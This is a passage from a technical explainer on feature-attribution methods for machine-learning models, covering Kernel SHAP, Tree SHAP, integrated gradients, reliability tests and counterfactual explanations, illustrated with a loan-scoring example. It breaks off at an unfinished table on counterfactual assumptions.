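where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, coalitions of one or three get a weight of 0.25 and coalitions of two get 0.125. LIME's weights fall steadily as more features disappear, but these are largest at both ends, where a feature is either nearly alone or joining nearly all the others. For the empty and full coalitions the weight is infinite, which means that the fitted formula must match them exactly.

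The loan model shows how this recovers Shapley values. With equally common applicants, the formula must start at 0.45 and reach 0.80, so the two attributions must sum to 0.35. Income alone adds 0.20 and debt alone adds 0.10, leaving a shortfall of 0.05. The two single-feature coalitions have equal weights, so least squares divides the shortfall equally, giving 0.225 for income and 0.125 for debt. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all coalitions always gives the exact Shapley values. A regression over a sample of coalitions approximates them, and they found that it needed fewer model evaluations than sampling orders for similar accuracy.

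Kernel SHAP works with any endpoint but requires many queries. With 2,000 coalitions, and the missing features in each filled in from 100 baseline applicants in turn, a single explanation takes 200,000 scores.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional expectations, but assumed that features were independent to compute them. Kernel SHAP therefore normally gives interventional values. Janzing and colleagues think that this approximation is better than the definition, and that attempts to "improve" SHAP by making it properly conditional are a mistake.

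### Tree SHAP

Many models for tabular data add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. Each split in a tree sends an input left or right depending on one feature, and the leaf it reaches gives the output. Lundberg, Erion and Lee's Tree SHAP uses this structure to avoid going through coalitions one by one.

To find the value of one coalition, the algorithm starts at the top of the tree. If the coalition includes the feature at a split, the algorithm follows the applicant's branch. If not, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. Doing this separately for every coalition would take a number of steps proportional to T × L × 2^M, where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in a tree, and M is the number of features. Tree SHAP instead goes through each tree once, tracking the proportion of coalitions of each size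 that reach each leaf. This takes a number of steps proportional to T × L × D², where D is the maximum depth.

The fraud model has 250 trees of up to six levels, with at most 64 leaves each, so the computation takes about 576,000 steps instead of 2.5 × 10³⁰. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

Tree SHAP corrects an inconsistency in an older method, which followed an input's path down the tree and credited each change in the average output to the feature at that split. In a model that predicts risk from fever and cough and splits on fever first, the average risk for a patient with both symptoms rises from 20 to 40 at the fever split and to 80 at the cough split, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. A second model is the same except that it adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough and splits on cough first.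 The average now rises from 25 to 50 at the cough split and to 90 at the fever split, so cough gets only 25, even though the second model depends on it more. Cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. Shapley values are consistent, meaning that a feature's attribution never falls when its contribution to every coalition of other features rises or stays the same.

Weighting branches by training counts causes a different problem with correlated features. Suppose a tree has a leaf for each of the four combinations in the earlier population, where almost everyone has both advantages or neither. If the tree splits on income first, income gets about 0.275 and debt gets about 0.025. If it splits on debt first, income gets about 0.075 and debt gets about 0.225. Both trees compute the same score for every applicant, so the difference comes entirely from the order of the splits.

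*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods with implementation invariance, the property that attributions depend only on the function a model computes. Exact interventional and conditional SHAP values have this property, but the example shows that it fails for the version of Tree SHAP based on training counts. Newer versions of Tree SHAP can instead use a set of baseline inputs and give exact interventional values, which makes them easier to interpret.

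### Integrated gradients

For a neural network, a natural starting point is the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes with each feature. The gradient can be badly misleading when the output has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of the model 1 − e^(−5x) at the input x = 1. Raising x from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the feature looks almost irrelevant.

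Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b to the input x. The integrated gradient for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at b + α(x − b) dα

The software picks a baseline and computes the gradient at many evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the input. For each feature, it averages the gradients and multiplies the result by the feature's change from the baseline. The attributions should add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. If the computed total is noticeably off, the software needs more points.

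The loan formula can take fractional inputs, so the method works on it too. Both features start at 0, the baseline with neither advantage, and rise together to 1. Along this path, income's slope is 0.3 + 0.2D, which averages 0.4, and debt's slope is 0.1 + 0.2I, which averages 0.2. These averages match the Shapley values for the same baseline.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first feature is always smaller along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output to it. Shapley values attribute half to each feature, because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference between these results somewhat subjective.

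Integrated gradients needs access to gradients, so an endpoint that returns only predictions is not enough. It also doesn't work on decision trees, because their output is constant except where it jumps. But it needs few calls for models with many inputs, because each gradient computation covers all features at once. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calls are enough. By comparison, adding the pixels of a 100 × 100 image one at a time takes 10,000 model calls for each ordering of the pixels.

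For integrated gradients, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image. With that baseline, a pixel that is black in the input always gets an attribution of zero, even if the model relies on its being black. The recommendation also suits lending poorly, because an applicant with a near-zero score is an exceptionally bad risk rather than a neutral one. A lender can average over many baseline applicants instead, but some points between each baseline and the real applicant will still have impossible values, such as 0.4 for a yes-or-no feature like low debt.

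### Summaries of the whole model

All the methods so far explain one prediction at a time. The simplest global summary averages the absolute value of each feature's attribution over many inputs. For the loan model with equally common applicants, the mean absolute Shapley value is 0.20 for income and 0.10 for debt.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. Software shuffles one column of the data, so that applicants get each other's values, and records how much the model's error increases. If the loan model's scores match the true repayment rates, its mean squared error is 0.195. In a large sample, shuffling income raises the error by about 0.085, to 0.28, and shuffling debt raises it by about 0.025, to 0.22. Income therefore looks 3.4 times as important as debt, compared with twice as important by mean absolute Shapley value. The two ratios needn't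 agree, because permutation importance measures the increase in error and Shapley values measure how far scores move.

This method requires known outcomes, which a lender lacks for recent loans. It also gives misleading results when features are correlated. If everyone has both advantages or neither, shuffling income still increases the error by 0.085. But a lender could remove income and retrain the model without losing accuracy, because debt carries the same information.

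Partial dependence shows how the average score changes with one feature. Software sets that feature to a chosen value for everyone, leaves the other features unchanged and averages the scores. If each type of applicant is equally common, the average is 0.25 when everyone's income is set to low and 0.65 when it is set to high. The 0.65 is also the coalition value for income in the first Shapley calculation, since both use the same averaging.

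*midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) points out that correlated features again lead to averages over unrealistic cases, and describes an alternative called accumulated local effects. This method measures how the prediction changes when a feature changes slightly among people who already have similar values of it, then adds up those changes in the prediction. Even without correlation, one average curve can hide interactions, which plotting a separate curve for each person reveals. In the loan model, the curves for people with high debt rise by 0.3 and the curves for people with low debt rise by 0.5.

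### What each method needs

The amount of computation depends directly on the number of features for some methods, and mostly on the accuracy the user wants for others.

| Method | Access | Work required | Effect of more features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Endpoint | One score per altered copy, 5,000 in the original timings | No fixed increase, but a good fit may need more copies |
| Exact Shapley values | Endpoint and baseline data | Every coalition, for every baseline input | Doubles with each feature |
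| Kernel SHAP | Endpoint and baseline data | Sampled coalitions × baseline inputs | More samples for the same accuracy |
| Tree SHAP with training counts | The trees and their counts | Proportional to T × L × D² | Little direct effect |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients and a baseline | 20 to 300 gradient calls | Little direct effect |
| Permutation importance | Endpoint and data with outcomes | One pass through the data per shuffle | Proportional |
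| Partial dependence | Endpoint and a sample of inputs | One pass through the sample per plotted value | Proportional |

Computation time also depends on the speed of the model. In tests by Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes for a large image network.

### Settings to record before comparing attributions

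For one applicant and one unchanged formula, income has received 0.15, 0.20, 0.225, 0.40 and about 0.45 in this section, all from correct calculations. Two attributions are comparable only if the following match:

1. **The model version and the output.** Explaining the decision instead of the score can change the result completely. With a cut-off of 0.6, only applicants with both advantages get a loan. Measured against someone with neither, income and debt each get exactly half the credit for the approval, compared with 67% and 33% for the score.
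2. **The features.** An attribution for "debt" is not comparable with one for "credit card debt" unless the record shows how to combine the columns.
3. **The baseline.** This means the actual inputs or the rule for sampling them, including how many and from which dates.
4. **The rule for missing features.** A formula is safer than a name. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for filling in features according to cause and effect, and "random" for what most other papers call interventional. If high income always caused low debt in the correlated population, the causal rule would give about 0.275 and 0.025 instead of 0.20 and 0.10.
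5. **The algorithm and its settings.** These include the software version, the random seed, the number of samples or steps, and for LIME the distance measure and the width σ.
6. **The display.** Percentages, absolute values and "top five" lists all discard information that a later comparison may need.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a similar ten-item checklist and shows that the answers can fit in a short paragraph. Its example for a credit-risk model records 14 features, 1,000 baseline applicants and the interventional rule. The example also includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

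If two attributions differ even though all these settings match, the first step is to repeat both with more samples and several random seeds to check for sampling error. If the settings don't match, the difference may come entirely from them rather than from the model. For example, if a lender's applicants changed from the evenly mixed population to the perfectly correlated one, and the lender updated its baseline to match, our applicant's interventional attribution to income would fall from 0.225 to 0.20 even though the formula and her application stayed the same.

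## Testing whether an attribution can be relied on

A correctly computed attribution can still mislead its reader. Suppose a model has one feature, x, and outputs 1 if x exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the average output is 0.5, so at x = 0.9 the Shapley value of x is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The output is 1 for any x above 0.5, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from this attribution that changing x slightly from 0.9 would change the output.

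At x = 0.51 the attribution is 0.5 again, but here lowering x by 0.01 would change the output to 0. The attribution compares the output with an average, while sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes, so knowing one is not enough to work out the other.

The two things to check are therefore faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and whether the explanation answers the reader's question. The usual tests mostly check faithfulness.

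### Repeat with new random samples

The quickest test is to rerun the calculation with different random seeds. For example, the loan applicant with high income and low debt has a Shapley value of 0.225 for income when the four kinds of applicant are equally common. If the software samples feature orders, each order gives 0.20 or 0.25, so the standard error after 100 orders is only 0.0025. If it samples baseline applicants, each one gives 0.40, 0.50 or 0, so the standard error after 100 applicants is about 0.023, a tenth of the attribution. In this case, adding baseline applicants is more useful than adding orders.

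In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) raised the number of samples until the attributions stopped changing noticeably. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, they settled on 3,000 samples for both LIME and Kernel SHAP.

Passing this test only means that the sampling error is small. The threshold model's misleading 0.5 would come out the same every time.

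Retraining the model can change attributions much more than resampling does. Suppose again that every applicant has both advantages or neither. For each existing applicant, the formulas 0.2 + 0.6I and 0.2 + 0.6D then give the same score, and retraining could produce either formula. A faithful ranking puts income first for one formula and debt first for the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a general version of this result. When features are collinear, meaning they carry nearly the same information, no ranking can simultaneously be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete (ordering every pair of features). A lender in this position could give up completeness and report income and debt as tied.

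### Vary the baseline

In the threshold model, x = 0.9 gets an attribution of 1 against a baseline of 0.2 but 0 against a baseline of 0.6. Changing the baseline can also reverse the ranking of the loan applicant's income and debt, as in the earlier comparison of four baselines. A conclusion is safer to act on if it holds for every baseline the reader could reasonably have in mind.

This test can't show which baseline is right. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues tried two baselines for integrated gradients, one with every feature set to its average and one with every feature set to its minimum. The minimum generally worked better for their tasks, but they saw no way to know this in advance without strong knowledge of the model and data.

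### Remove or alter highly ranked features

If a feature ranking is faithful, replacing the top features should change the output more than replacing the bottom ones. This is easy to test through an endpoint, but the results can be hard to interpret. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the output may change only because the altered inputs look unlike anything in the training data.

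The test can also be circular. In the threshold model, replacing x = 0.9 with a random value lowers the output by 1 in half of cases, for an average drop of 0.5. This matches the attribution exactly because both calculations make the same comparison. The attribution passes the test, but the reader still doesn't know how small changes in x affect the output.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR removes the information in the highest-ranked features, trains a new model on the altered data and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on altered inputs, they are no longer outside its training distribution. The procedure takes a lot of computation because it trains five models for each combination of attribution method and removal level.

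Retraining a model after removing features can also make an important feature look useless, because accuracy may not fall until all the features that carry the same information are gone. *GANMEX* (2020) adds that retraining produces a series of new models, so the results are more informative about which features matter in the dataset than about the original model. They are therefore less useful to a lender that has to explain why the original model refused an application.

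For images, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry attributions. There were already signs of this in the 2021 work on fine-grained explanations, where smoothing one method's attributions raised its ROAR performance to about the level of its smoother competitors.

### Compare with a randomised model

An explanation of a trained model should look different from an explanation of a model that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to saliency maps, which show an attribution for each pixel. They replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the maps before and after.

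Maps made from plain gradients changed substantially when the model's weights were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, did not change even when all the weights were random. Guided Backpropagation's maps can't help anyone debug a model, because they look the same whether the model is good or useless.

Randomising the model's layers scrambled the signs of the integrated gradients attributions almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomised. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the shape of the image shows through. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures much like some saliency maps, so people can't judge by eye whether an attribution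 is faithful to the model.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also describes a second test, which used networks trained on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. A lender could run the same test on a loan model by shuffling the repayment records, retraining the model and checking that the attributions change.

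The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing such a check as a necessary condition that even the simplest methods should meet. Passing proves little, because an attribution can depend on the weights and still be wrong. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also disputes the test's value for comparing explanation methods.

### Try models with known answers

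The loan model can serve as a test for software meant to compute interventional Shapley values. If each type of applicant is equally common, the software should return 0.225 for income and 0.125 for debt. Any other result indicates a bug or an unexpected setting, such as a different baseline.

Of the five tests, only this one compares an attribution with a right answer. But a tool that handles two yes/no features correctly may still be inaccurate on 87 correlated ones, so the test model should resemble the real one as closely as possible. None of these tests rules out deception, because someone can build a model to mislead explanation methods.

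### What attributions cannot reveal about a complex model

Two more models, A and B, each take a single feature x, again uniform between 0 and 1. Model A outputs x. Model B outputs 0.4 when x is at most 0.8, and 1.8 − x when x is higher. Both have an average output of 0.5 and output 0.9 at x = 0.9, so both give an attribution of 0.4 there. But raising x slightly from 0.9 would increase A's output and decrease B's. Someone who had only the prediction and the attribution couldn't tell the models apart.

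Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, no rule for reading attributions can beat random guessing at questions such as "would raising this feature raise the output?" if the rule has to work for every possible model. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy the efficiency axiom and, when a model has no interactions between features, base each feature's attribution only on that feature's part of the model. The result holds because, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model shows that behaviour and receives that attribution.

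The theorem has two main assumptions. The baseline must include inputs outside the neighbourhood the reader cares about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to behave differently on those inputs. Neural networks normally meet the second assumption, but the loan formula does not because it has only four possible inputs.

The theorem is about the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable for models trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict if the output was sensitive to a feature and which direction of change in the feature would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, probably because both tests are about small changes, but no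 method did well on images.

One proposed method is to change the feature and query the model directly. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its input, and a user wants to detect output changes of more than 1% when one feature moves by up to 5%. By the formula proposed for this method, five random queries would find such a change with a probability of about 92%. For ten features that vary together, similar reliability takes about 20,000 queries. Direct querying is therefore practical for a question about one feature of one application, but takes many queries for open-ended searches.

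Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) set a weaker requirement in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with all the models that the reader considers possible. They first discard those that don't match the prediction, then those that don't match the explanation. The explanation is informative if, on some sample of other inputs, the models left after the second step can produce fewer patterns of predictions than those left after the first.

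Even exact interventional SHAP values fail this test if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree of unknown depth. The values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share a feature value with the input being explained. A deep enough tree can produce any predictions on a finite list of other inputs by using tiny leaves that don't change the SHAP values. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations doesn't help. SHAP becomes informative if the reader knows a limit on the depth, because this also limits the number of leaves available for such adjustments. The fraud model adds up 250 trees, which allows far more of these adjustments than a single tree would.

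An informative explanation can still be useless if it rules out very little. But the definition counts only what a reader can rule out with certainty, which an engineer looking for a bug rarely needs. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for debugging and exploring data. They are concerned about high-risk decisions, where people expect to be able to rely on an explanation.

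### The dispute over SHAP and relevance

The example from Létoffé and colleagues in which SHAP gives zero to the feature that determines the prediction is small enough to check by hand:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, x₁ is 1, so the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, and only x₁ seems relevant. If all four inputs are equally common, the average output is 0.75. Adding x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. Adding x₂ first raises it to 1.25, and adding x₁ then lowers it to 1. So x₁ contributes 0.25 in one order and −0.25 in the other, which average to a Shapley value of 0, while x₂ has a Shapley value of 0.25.

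No one disputes the arithmetic. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and by that definition the result is backwards. But SHAP divides the difference between the model's output and its average output among the features, and someone who learned only that x₂ was 1 would rightly expect a higher output. Létoffé and colleagues also give examples with continuous models, so the problem isn't limited to small tables.

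Their alternative gives a coalition a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, then computes Shapley values as usual. In the example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. This suits a reader who wants to know what was sufficient for the result, but it discards the size of each feature's effect. For the loan applicant with a score of 0.8, neither income nor debt alone guarantees that score, so each gets 0.5 even though income moves the score more.

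The choice of definition often changes how the top features are ranked. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under the two definitions on 11 datasets, using a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. The average was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers but close to 0 on handwritten digits. The results don't show which definition a reader needs.

### A negative attribution need not mean a protective cause

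Even a faithful attribution can suggest something false about the world. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The reading follows the formula

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the amount of carbohydrate eaten, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, and what they eat has no connection with whether they have it.

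If the reading is 125, the formula gives a probability of diabetes of about 91% when C is 25, 15% when C is 50, and less than 0.01% when C is 100. A large breakfast explains the high reading, so there is less reason to suspect diabetes. An accurate model has to use breakfast this way, so high carbohydrate intake gets a negative attribution even though eating more carbohydrate doesn't protect anyone from diabetes.

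Statisticians call this collider bias. Two independent causes, here breakfast and diabetes, become associated once we know the value of their common effect. Looking at each feature alone would avoid the problem but miss real interactions. Martin and Haufe instead calculate what would happen if someone set the other features by intervention, which gives carbohydrate an attribution of zero. Their method requires a diagram of what causes what, which generally can't be derived from data alone. Most lenders don't have such a diagram for their features, so they should avoid causal language when describing attributions.

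### How defenders reply

One response is to use simpler models. If a model is a sum of curves, one for each feature, a feature's SHAP value is the height of its curve minus the curve's average. Changing a feature then changes its SHAP value and the prediction by the same amount. Showing readers the whole curve also avoids the threshold problem, because they can see that it is flat between 0.5 and 1.

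Another is to report interactions separately. The applicant with a score of 0.8 would then see 0.3 for income, 0.1 for low debt and 0.2 for having both, instead of 0.4 and 0.2. She could use these three numbers to work out how much her score would fall if she lost either advantage, which she can't do with the usual two. This is harder with more features, since the fraud model's 87 features form 3,741 pairs, not counting larger groups.

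A third approach is to state where an explanation holds. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease. In a plot of one patient and 50 similar patients, the SHAP value for age rises with age. But increasing the patient's age while keeping everything else fixed lowers the predicted risk. Changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age does not show those changes.

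Their remedy is to vary the age of every patient in the group and draw the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as a band around the plot. The plot is a fair guide to how the model behaves for similar patients if the band is narrow, but readers should not use it for that purpose if the band is wide. They also prove that SHAP values become informative, in the sense of the 2025 paper, when reported with a region in which the values stay nearly constant.

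These replies concede much of the criticism. The band comes from querying the model repeatedly, which Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend. None of the three solves the breakfast problem, because the carbohydrate curve would slope downwards even in a simple additive model.

### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree on the top features, their order or their signs. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared.

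The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features, and stronger still on news articles. On the articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.

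For images, the result depended on whether the methods scored patches or individual pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored patches, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns against directly comparing attributions for pixels and patches.

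Some disagreement between attribution methods is inevitable because they measure different things. At x = 0.9 in the threshold model, the gradient is 0 and the Shapley value is 0.5, and both are correct. Agreement is weak evidence that attributions are faithful, since two methods can agree because they share a baseline or a formula. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This may spare users some confusion, but it doesn't show that the explanations are faithful.

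In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7%. Their main reasons were that a method had better theory or was newer (33%), that its result matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

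When attribution methods disagree, it is better to return to the question the reader wanted answered. If an applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help, the lender can run the model with that income and doesn't need to decide which attribution method was right.

### A benchmark with no overall winner

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared five methods on artificial data with 20 features, of which only five or six affected the outcome. Because Katakam wrote the formulas that generated the data, the benchmark could include a correct attribution for each case. The table shows the average rank correlation between each method's attributions and the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match:

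| Method | Linear formula | Nonlinear formula | Formula with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient × input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, filters out directions in which the gradients are weak across the training data, then multiplies the gradients by the input's distance from a baseline. LIME nearly matched it on the linear formula, as expected of a method that fits linear models, but came last on the other two formulas.

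Katakam also ran ROAR on two real datasets, one about incomes and one about credit card defaults. Integrated gradients did best on the income data, where AGOP-IxG came last, and LIME did best on the default data, where AGOP-IxG came third. All the differences were small, and Katakam concludes that no method dominates.

One weakness of the artificial tests is that the correct attributions come from the formula that generated the data, while the methods explain a neural network trained on those data. On the sparse nonlinear data, SHAP assigned 41% of its attribution to features that had no effect in the formula. This may not be an error, because the network had memorised its training labels, including their random noise, and may have used those features to do so.

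The benchmark's definition of a correct attribution also favours some methods. For the two harder formulas, the benchmark defines the correct attribution as the slope of the formula times the input, which is close to what AGOP-IxG computes. Under that definition, the correct attribution for the threshold model at x = 0.9 would be 0, and the exact Shapley value of 0.5 would count as a mistake.

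## Finding changes that would reverse a decision

A lender that wants to know what would have got an applicant approved can alter the application and score it again. Counterfactual methods do this systematically, searching for the closest input that gets a different decision. Bhatt and colleagues write the problem as

minimise d(x, c) over all c for which f(c) ≠ f(x)

where x is the real input, f gives the model's decision and d measures distance. The method comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell.

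In the loan model with a cut-off of 0.6, the applicant with high income and high debt has only one counterfactual, which is the change to low debt given earlier. An applicant with low income and high debt also has only one, but it requires changing both features, because low debt alone would give her a score of 0.3 and high income alone would give her 0.5.

### Choosing a distance

Features come in different units, so the software needs a rule for how many dollars of income count as much as a year in a job. It usually divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between the values in the training data and the feature's median, and adds up the results. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that this makes the relative weight of features somewhat arbitrary.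 A year in a job might count as much as $5,000 of income with one lender's data and $10,000 with another's.

Suppose a model rejects an applicant who has been in her job for three years. It would approve her if she earned $8,000 more, stayed a year longer, or did any proportional mix of the two, such as earning $4,000 more and staying six months longer.

| Scale | Distance for $8,000 more | Distance for one more year | Nearest counterfactual |
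|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 equals one year | 1.6 | 1 | Stay a year longer |
| $10,000 equals one year | 0.8 | 1 | Earn $8,000 more |

Both rows use the same applicant and model. Straight-line distance on the first scale would give a third answer, about $2,250 more and nearly nine months longer.

Barocas and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much money, effort or time a change would require of the applicant. But these amounts vary from person to person, and a lender could learn them only by collecting more information about people's private lives.

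### Keeping the advice possible

The software should hold fixed any feature that the applicant can't change and limit the others to feasible ranges. Age, for example, can only go up. Organization C, which took part in the 2020 interviews, wants to use counterfactuals to tell people how to correct errors in their applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The organization lets experts enter limits like these through an interface.

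If a refusal depended mostly on a feature that the applicant can't change, a search restricted to changeable features will give her the impression that she could have controlled the result. Someone who wants to challenge a decision may therefore need an unrestricted search.

A counterfactual can have a feasible value for every feature and still describe a person unlike any real applicant. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) exclude such results with an isolation forest, a set of random trees that flags a point as an outlier if a few random splits are enough to separate it from the rest. Without this constraint, 68% of the counterfactuals for the German Credit dataset were plausible, compared with 18% for a dataset about seeds. With it, all were plausible, but that was guaranteed because they used the same forest to set the constraint and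 to judge the results.

"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" recommends giving people several different counterfactuals, since the nearest one may not suit them. However, each counterfactual reveals more of the lender's model.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) points out that using a counterfactual as advice assumes that a person can change the listed features without affecting the others. In the example above, a year in the job counts as much as $8,000 of income. If the applicant moves to a job that pays $8,000 more, she loses her three years of tenure and ends up $24,000 short. If she instead stays for six months and gets a $4,000 raise, she qualifies.

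### How hard the search is

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects results on which models allow a fast search. Below, "easy" means that the time needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. "Hard" means NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm would prove that P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

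| Model | Finding the nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Single decision tree | Easy |
| Single linear classifier | Easy |
| Monotonic model (raising a feature never lowers the score) | Easy |
| Nearest-neighbour model | Hard for yes/no features, easy for continuous features with straight-line distance |
| Neural network with standard (ReLU) units | Hard |
| Ensemble of trees or of linear classifiers | Hard |

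For a single tree, software can go through the leaves that give the desired decision, find the point in each that is nearest to the original input, and keep the closest. For an ensemble, it has to consider combinations of one leaf from each tree. The fraud model described earlier, with 250 trees of up to 64 leaves, has up to 64²⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁵¹, although many are impossible because their leaves have contradictory conditions. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of trees. But the exponent probably grows with the number of trees, so this result is little help for a model with 250.

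Finding changes that would reverse a decision may be hard even when people can read the model. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) finds that this problem is intractable in general for lists of if-then rules, but tractable when certain parameters are small.

Approximating the best change is also hard. Artelt and colleagues score a change by its size plus the squared gap between the model's output and the requested one. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a score within any fixed factor of the best, or even within a factor that grows exponentially with the model's size. The proof covers neural networks with one hidden layer, sums of trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes/no features. The question is largely open for continuous features.

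These are worst-case results, and typical cases can be much easier. Khouna and colleagues searched for counterfactuals in ensembles of 100 trees, each up to five levels deep, on ten datasets. Their method divides each numerical feature into the intervals between the trees' split points, because the model treats all values within an interval alike. For one common type of ensemble, the median time to find a counterfactual and prove it optimal ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across the datasets. With the plausibility constraint, it ranged from 9 to 43 seconds. These times are too slow for the fraud model's 200-millisecond limit but fast enough for a refusal letter.

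An exact solver can also give a guarantee for a particular applicant if it has to stop early. If its best counterfactual so far requires a change of size 12, and it has proved that no counterfactual requires a change smaller than 10, the recommended change is at most 20% larger than necessary. Faster heuristic methods give no such guarantee, and Khouna and colleagues cite cases where these methods recommended changes more than ten times larger than necessary. Artelt and colleagues think a reasonably good counterfactual is often enough. But the errors may be uneven, so that some applicants are told to make near-minimal changes and others much larger ones for no good reason.

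The exact method needs access to the trees. Someone with only an endpoint usually can't prove that no closer input would change the decision.

### Three assumptions about a savings target

Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and advises her to increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so she would reach that balance at 34.

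Her plan assumes that going past the target does no harm and that the advice will survive two birthdays. She may also assume that similar applicants would get similar advice. The counterfactual guarantees none of this, because it describes the model at a single point. Each of the following rules is consistent with the advice she received:

| Assumption | A rule that would break it |
|---|---|
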